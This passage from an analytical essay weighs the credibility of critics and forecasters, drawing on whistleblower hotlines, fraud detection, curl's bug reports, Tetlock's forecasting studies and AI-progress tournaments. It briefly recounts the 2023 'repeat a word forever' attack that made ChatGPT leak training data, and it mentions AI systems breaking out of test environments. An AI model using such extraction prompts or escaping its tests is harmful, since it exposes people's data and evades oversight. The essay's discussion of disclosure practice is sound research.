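| Total | 412 | 588 |

Of the 412 substantiated reports, 225 (55%) are named, compared with 225 (38%) of the 588 others. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4 for a named report and about 0.7 for an anonymous one. Overall, a report has a 41% chance of being substantiated, which rises to 50% if it is named and falls to 34% if it is anonymous. Combining medians from different organisations is crude, but the 41% is close to the 44% that NAVEX reports.

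The ratio probably overstates how strongly giving a name indicates honesty. Investigators can phone a named reporter with questions, but at the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up, so some true anonymous reports must fail for lack of detail. NAVEX leaves out cases closed for insufficient information. If many of those were anonymous, including them would widen the gap.

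Reports made in person turn out to be true most often, perhaps because managers filter them first. A manager who hears a complaint in the office probably logs it only if it seems to deserve an investigation.

Third parties are the hotline users most like outside critics. Investigators uphold their reports less often than those of employees. Anonymity can't be the reason, because third parties are less likely to report anonymously (45% against 58%), but they may see less of what happens inside. They are more useful on accounting, which makes up more than twice as large a share of their reports as of employees' reports. A third of third-party reports still prove true, far above the 5% of strangers' security reports that the maintainers of curl, the free data-transfer program, were confirming in 2025.

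The subject of a report matters more than who made it. Across all the organisations combined, investigators substantiated 83% of reports of imminent threats, 74% of those about misused company property and 64% of those about health and safety. They substantiated 45% of harassment complaints, 32% of discrimination complaints and 16% of retaliation complaints.

Missing stock and unsafe machinery leave evidence that an investigator can inspect. Discrimination and retaliation depend on why somebody made a decision, which is much harder to establish. Retaliation complaints also usually accuse a manager, so the company is judging its own management. The 16% could mean that employees often misread ordinary discipline as revenge or that companies are reluctant to find against their managers, and the figures don't show which.

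Substantiation rates vary even more between organisations, ranging from 8% to 83% among the middle 80%. Employees are unlikely to differ that much in honesty between companies, so much of the spread must come from what they report and how companies investigate and keep records. The rate for accounting reports also fell from 61% to 46% in a single year.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Researchers have also started from proven frauds and asked who uncovered them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied all the reported cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators detected much of the fraud, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job it is to watch companies, did not detect most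 of it. In the published version, employees uncovered about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Money helps to explain this, as does access to information. An American who exposes fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, and such frauds are common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds and 14% of the others. Dyck and his colleagues found no sign that these rewards produced more frivolous cases, which casts doubt on the idea that critics who stand to gain deserve less belief. Rewards may attract opportunists, but they also compensate people who know about a fraud for the careers they are likely to lose by reporting it.

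Later studies also found that insiders and other informants help uncover fraud. Transparency International's *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust* cites a 2024 global study in which tips uncovered 43% of fraud cases, three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method.

But the 43% is a share of discovered frauds, so it doesn't show how many tips were false. The hotline files show how many reports the companies themselves judged to be false.

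Undiscovered frauds are also missing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how many there are by studying the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced all its clients to hire new auditors, who had good reason to search the books. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Companies may have recorded some accurate reports of the other frauds as unsubstantiated.

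### Does it matter who reports a software flaw?

A project that receives a security report can often find out whether it is true by running the reporter's code. Many companies and free software projects therefore accept reports from strangers, and some pay for valid ones through programs called bug bounties. A good report names the affected version and gives steps that trigger the fault. If the steps work, the fault exists, whatever the reporter's degree, employer or manners.

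The project still has to decide whether the fault is a security problem, which is partly a matter of judgement. A program that crashes when its own user gives it nonsense has a bug, but perhaps not one an attacker could use. The project is again judging criticism of its own work, though a reporter who disagrees can publish the steps to reproduce the fault for others to try.

Most reports turn out to be invalid. Facebook received 13,233 in 2015 and found 526 of them valid, or about 4%. That was years before language models could write a plausible report, so a low rate of valid reports is normal for a well-known target that pays for them.

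HackerOne, the platform that curl uses, gives reporters reputation points based on how projects handle their reports. A reporter gains seven points when a project fixes the reported flaw, and loses five if the project marks the report as not applicable or ten if it marks it as spam. A reporter's signal is their average points per report. Someone with three fixed flaws and one inapplicable report has a signal of (21 − 5) ÷ 4 = 4. Projects can refuse reports from people whose signal is too low. The score helps projects judge regular reporters, but curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, found it useless against newcomers.

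curl shows how quickly the value of a signal can change. In earlier years its team had confirmed more than 15% of the security reports it received. The share fell below 5% in 2025, when Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of all submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model.

Out of 100 reports, 5 were right and 20 were slop. A perfect slop detector would have left 80 reports, 5 of them right, so the share of correct reports would have risen only from 5% to about 6%. The detector would have been useful because it would have cut the team's work by a fifth, but the team would still have had to check 75 wrong reports.

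The use of AI was also a poor reason to reject a report. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and it led to dozens of fixes. Unlike the senders of slop, Rogers had checked what the tools produced.

Stenberg stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The reward program had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. He hoped that ending it would give people less reason to send unchecked reports. curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, but it soon moved back, still without rewards.

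This is the opposite of the lesson from health-care fraud, probably because an employee who accuses a company of fraud may lose a career, while a stranger with a language model can produce a bug report in a minute. Rewards work badly when people can guess with so little effort or risk. If one such bug report in a hundred earned $500, the sender would make an average of $5 a minute and lose nothing on the other ninety-nine.

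The flood of reports reaching curl by May 2026 was of much better quality. The tools had improved and the payments had stopped, so curl's experience can't show which change contributed more. It does show that a rule such as "ignore anything a machine wrote" could be sensible in early 2025 and harmful a year later.

### Could outsiders report flaws in AI models the same way?

In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and many colleagues from computer security, law and machine learning argued that the methods for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems lag far behind those for ordinary software. The bug bounty OpenAI opened in 2023, for example, covered security holes in the company's website and services but excluded harmful answers from its models.

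The paper proposes a standard report form that would record which version of the system the reporter used, how to reproduce the flaw, how serious it is and how often it occurs. It also recommends that companies accept reports about a much wider range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. Finally, it proposes a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models too.

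Reports about a model are harder to check than reports about curl, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a prompt produces dangerous instructions in 2% of attempts. A company that tries it 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, and might dismiss a correct report. It would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. This is why the form includes a question about how often a flaw occurs, and why a report is much easier to check when the reporter writes "it did this twice in 100 tries" than when they send a single screenshot.

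Companies can change a model without notice, so a true report may stop being reproducible before anyone tests it. Whether a harmful answer counts as a flaw also depends on the standard used, which is usually the company's own policy. A company could therefore close many reports by deciding that the behaviour is acceptable.

An episode from 2023 shows what the proposals would change. Researchers, most of them from Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, as security researchers often do. Anyone could then have tried the prompt, whether or not they trusted the researchers. But within days ChatGPT was warning users who tried it that they might be breaking OpenAI's rules, so checking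 the claim could have put their accounts at risk.

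## Do fame, confidence and track record predict who is right?

A curl maintainer can check a bug report by trying to reproduce the bug, but a forecast can't be tested when it is made. Listeners have to judge it by how well known the forecaster is, how confident they sound and what they predicted before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years studying how well such cues predict accuracy in political and economic forecasting.

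Tetlock began studying forecasts in the 1980s after noticing that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and collected about 28,000 predictions.

In Tetlock's study, as Jason Collins describes it in *Expert Political Judgment*, participants divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock then measured their calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. If it rains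 on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

The experts Philip Tetlock studied barely beat someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. The experts outperformed Berkeley undergraduates. But Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) that more knowledge stops helping at about the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine. They called the extra value of a PhD, a tenured post or a Nobel prize "disconcertingly close to zero".

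Tetlock compared thinking styles using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehog" and "fox". Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything and speak with great confidence, while foxes draw on many ideas and qualify what they say. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs moved theirs only 19% as far.

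Among these experts, however, fame was, if anything, a sign of being wrong. Hedgehogs made more mistakes but got more hits on Google. Tetlock's explanation, in *The problem with punditry*, is that a producer would rather book a guest who foresees a coup than one who expects more of the same. The most extreme pessimists gave an average probability of 70% to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time, and the most extreme optimists gave 65% to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time.

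Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, credited hedgehogs with some of the boldest correct predictions, including the civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But they also wrongly predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing countries. A group that wants early warning of disasters might still accept such false alarms and listen to a few hedgehogs.

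### Do Tetlock's results apply to technical warnings?

Tetlock's results apply best to warnings about how governments, companies or whole societies will behave. They apply less well to engineers who test seals in a laboratory, because those engineers get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get similar feedback and are among the best-calibrated professionals researchers have studied. Tetlock also left out questions he thought too easy, so the experts looked worse than they would have across everything they know.

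Technical warnings are often conditional too. Boisjoly warned that the seals might fail if NASA launched in the cold, not that a shuttle would fail in January 1986. The economist John Cochrane suggested that hedgehogs might do better at conditional forecasts because they understand causes. Tetlock and Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that there was virtually no evidence for this, and that it is hard to test. If a government adopts roughly the policy a forecaster meant and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can say the policy wasn't quite right. An engineer has less room for that excuse, because someone can often cool the seal to the stated temperature and see whether it fails.

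The study also gave everyone the same questions, while outside critics choose their own. A critic who reports a bug in an AI company's test is describing something that already exists, which none of Tetlock's experts had to do.

### When do listeners punish overconfidence?

Listeners do punish confident people for mistakes, if they find out about them. In the 2007 study *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues had people judge witnesses in a trial. People initially found confident witnesses more credible, but a witness who was shown to be wrong lost more credibility if they had been sure of the mistaken detail. A witness who had expressed doubt about that detail could end up more credible than one who had not.

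In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that participants who could see how accurate their advisers had been gave low ratings to those who had been confident and wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Confidence also made participants less interested in buying an adviser's record, which would have shown whether the confidence was justified.

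In experiments that Tenney and others published in 2019, people who had expressed too much confidence in words lost their advantage once listeners saw their results. Those who had expressed it through body language and tone of voice kept their advantage, probably because they had made no explicit claim that listeners could hold against them.

These findings suggest that overconfidence is riskiest for critics who write on forums about things readers can test, and much less risky for television guests who predict what AI will do in 2040.

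### Can a checklist identify the next Cassandra?

In Greek myth, Cassandra made true prophecies that nobody believed. Two former White House officials, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, wrote *Warnings* (2017) to help people recognise modern Cassandras. Clarke had run counterterrorism policy at the White House before the attacks of September 2001. The two studied disasters that an expert had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and used them to draw up a checklist of 24 features, which they called the Cassandra coefficient.

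| What the checklist covers | Examples of its features | Would a mistaken warning have them too? |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before, and it sounds outlandish | Often, since most imagined disasters never happen |
| The decision makers | Nobody is clearly responsible, and the subject is too complex for them | Yes, because these describe only the listeners |
| The warner | A proven expert who relies on data, feels responsible and may be abrasive | Possibly less often for expertise and data, but nobody has measured it |
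| The critics | They have money or reputations at stake, or lack expertise | Yes, because a critic with a bad motive can still be right |

Much of the checklist covers why people ignore warnings, which is useful to anyone trying to get a true one heard but is little help in judging whether a warning is true. A false alarm would also score well on most of it if it predicted an unprecedented disaster, was raised with a confused government and was opposed by a threatened industry.

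Clarke and Eddy built the checklist from disasters that happened, so, like the famous engineering cases, it leaves out warnings that proved wrong. No one seems to have published a test of it on such warnings, but the record of the bank analyst Meredith Whitney, one of the book's own experts, provides a small one. She became famous for warning in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and other local governments, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. She was as much a proven, data-driven expert then as in 2007, but nothing close to that happened.

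The book also applied the checklist to warnings that were unresolved in 2017. One was about a pandemic, and covid-19 arrived less than three years later, although many epidemiologists had expected something similar. Another was Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning about AI.

### Are people who were right before likely to be right again?

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, proposed a test in a 2009 post, *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*. He suggested finding disputes in which the usual opinion is clearly wrong and seeing who got them right. If good judgement explains their success, the other unpopular views they share deserve extra weight.

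The test also needs to count mistakes. If experts were right in 90 of 100 disputes with contrarians, someone who always rejected expert opinion would be right in the other ten, and would look brilliant to anyone who checked only those.

People also struggle to agree on which disputes are settled. Yudkowsky's examples included atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Physicists still disagree about many-worlds, so using it as a test mostly selects people who agree with Yudkowsky. These people may also read the same blogs, so their other shared opinions could come from one another, like those of the disciples of Goldman's guru.

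The assumption behind the test is still reasonable. According to a summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, people who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones and on questions outside their own fields. But Tetlock scored his forecasters on questions chosen in advance that had agreed answers.

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's record in an EA Forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He was addressing readers who had become more worried about AI because Yudkowsky was so worried. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his small team might build a superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cited later views, such as Yudkowsky's belief that a sudden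 breakthrough mattered more than large amounts of computing power.

One commenter objected to attacking anyone's credibility instead of their arguments, and said that Yudkowsky had set out his arguments at length, so people who disagreed could say where they thought he was wrong. Another largely agreed, but thought that someone with only ten hours to spend on a subject such as nanotechnology risk should probably spend most of them finding out whom to trust. A third pointed out that many people deferred to Yudkowsky, so they needed to know his record.

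Both positions are sound because they address different questions. A failed forecast from 1999 cannot show that an argument made in 2022 is invalid, but it is relevant to readers who haven't followed the argument and are relying on Yudkowsky's confidence. Garfinkel had mainly collected failures, but those readers also need to know about Yudkowsky's successes, because a list of failures alone is as misleading as a list of vindicated engineers.

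Yudkowsky had one later success. In 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave about 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is useful evidence but far too little to decide which of them is right about extinction.

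### Who forecast AI progress best?

In 2011 a US intelligence research agency launched much larger forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's group, one of five competing teams, found people who did consistently well, whom he called superforecasters. They are good but far from infallible. On the scale used by ForecastBench, a project that compares people with AI systems, perfect foresight scores 100 and giving every event a 50% chance scores 50. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the ordinary person 62.8. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, although they and the superforecasters answered different questions.

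In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

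| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists forecast AI more accurately, but both groups underestimated its progress. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

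The climate questions suggest caution about the specialists' lead on AI. The typical specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the typical superforecaster $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the specialists overestimated it by more. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology. The specialists may have known more about AI, or they may be optimists whose field happened to advance quickly.

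Forecasts from a survey of 421 people at the end of 2024 and start of 2025 were closer on AI. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk to "high", which it did.

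Over a year of forecasts on which everyone could be scored, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected them later. The difference could easily be chance, so the scores did not show which group was better at predicting the longer term.

Forecasts made in 2026 also went out of date quickly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of the institute's regular panel, held between 20 April and 11 May. Specialists expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours.

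AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median estimate was that in about 2054 AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take several years to validate the result. Todd, who had been accused of believing company hype, had given a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made one of the few accurate predictions, which Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

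Todd found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that developments the leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done quite well. Readers who ignored the leaders because they profit from excitement about AI would have been less accurate. But this profit motive gave the leaders reason to predict rapid progress whether or not it was coming, so their success in one period of rapid progress is weak evidence that they would have foreseen a slowdown.

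### Does a good record help with unprecedented disasters?

A good record on near-term questions may not show whom to believe about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. However, the participants were all fairly similar in accuracy and only 38 questions had answers, so the test could easily have missed a modest link. The result doesn't support citing good forecasters as proof that the risk is high or low.

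A track record of forecasting rare events takes a long time to build. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 separate threats a 3% chance of causing disaster, and another gives each a 0.38% chance. If none of them does, the likelihood ratio favours the second forecaster by only 1.7 to 1. It would take 100 harmless threats to raise the ratio to about 14 to 1, and there are not 100 technologies comparable to advanced AI.

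Skill might also fade as questions become more unusual. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to learn how their accuracy falls on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Tetlock's finding that short-term skill carries over to long-term forecasts came from economics and politics, where forecasters had precedents.

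Warnings about AI differ from past fears of new technology because many leading AI researchers are among those who are worried. People who dismiss the warnings often say that the warners have cried wolf. At a conference in 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world. Most of the historical fears were about much smaller harms. Some Victorian doctors thought railway travel could cause madness, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead wires after one killed a lineman in 1889. A 2008 lawsuit did claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly rejected the claim.

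At the same event, the journalist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount the warnings because companies keep releasing AI systems and the world doesn't end. That is fair to forecasts that gave a date, such as Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology or one Newport remembers an unnamed engineer making in 2023, but not to Hinton, whose 2023 forecast that AI would surpass people within five to twenty years runs to 2043. It also treats a call for precautions as a prediction, when someone who asks for a rule against a 5% danger was not mistaken just because nothing happened.

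A record of extinction forecasts can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. Counting the failures makes such warnings look worse than they are. Penalizing people only when their dates prove wrong also rewards vagueness, because a warning without a date can't be proved wrong.

People who warn of an AI disaster can be held to account sooner if they say what they expect to happen before it. For example, they could forecast how often AI systems will break out of test environments, or when a company will lose control of one for more than a week. The tournament's next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped make superintelligence a subject of public debate, will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and specialists put it at 9%.
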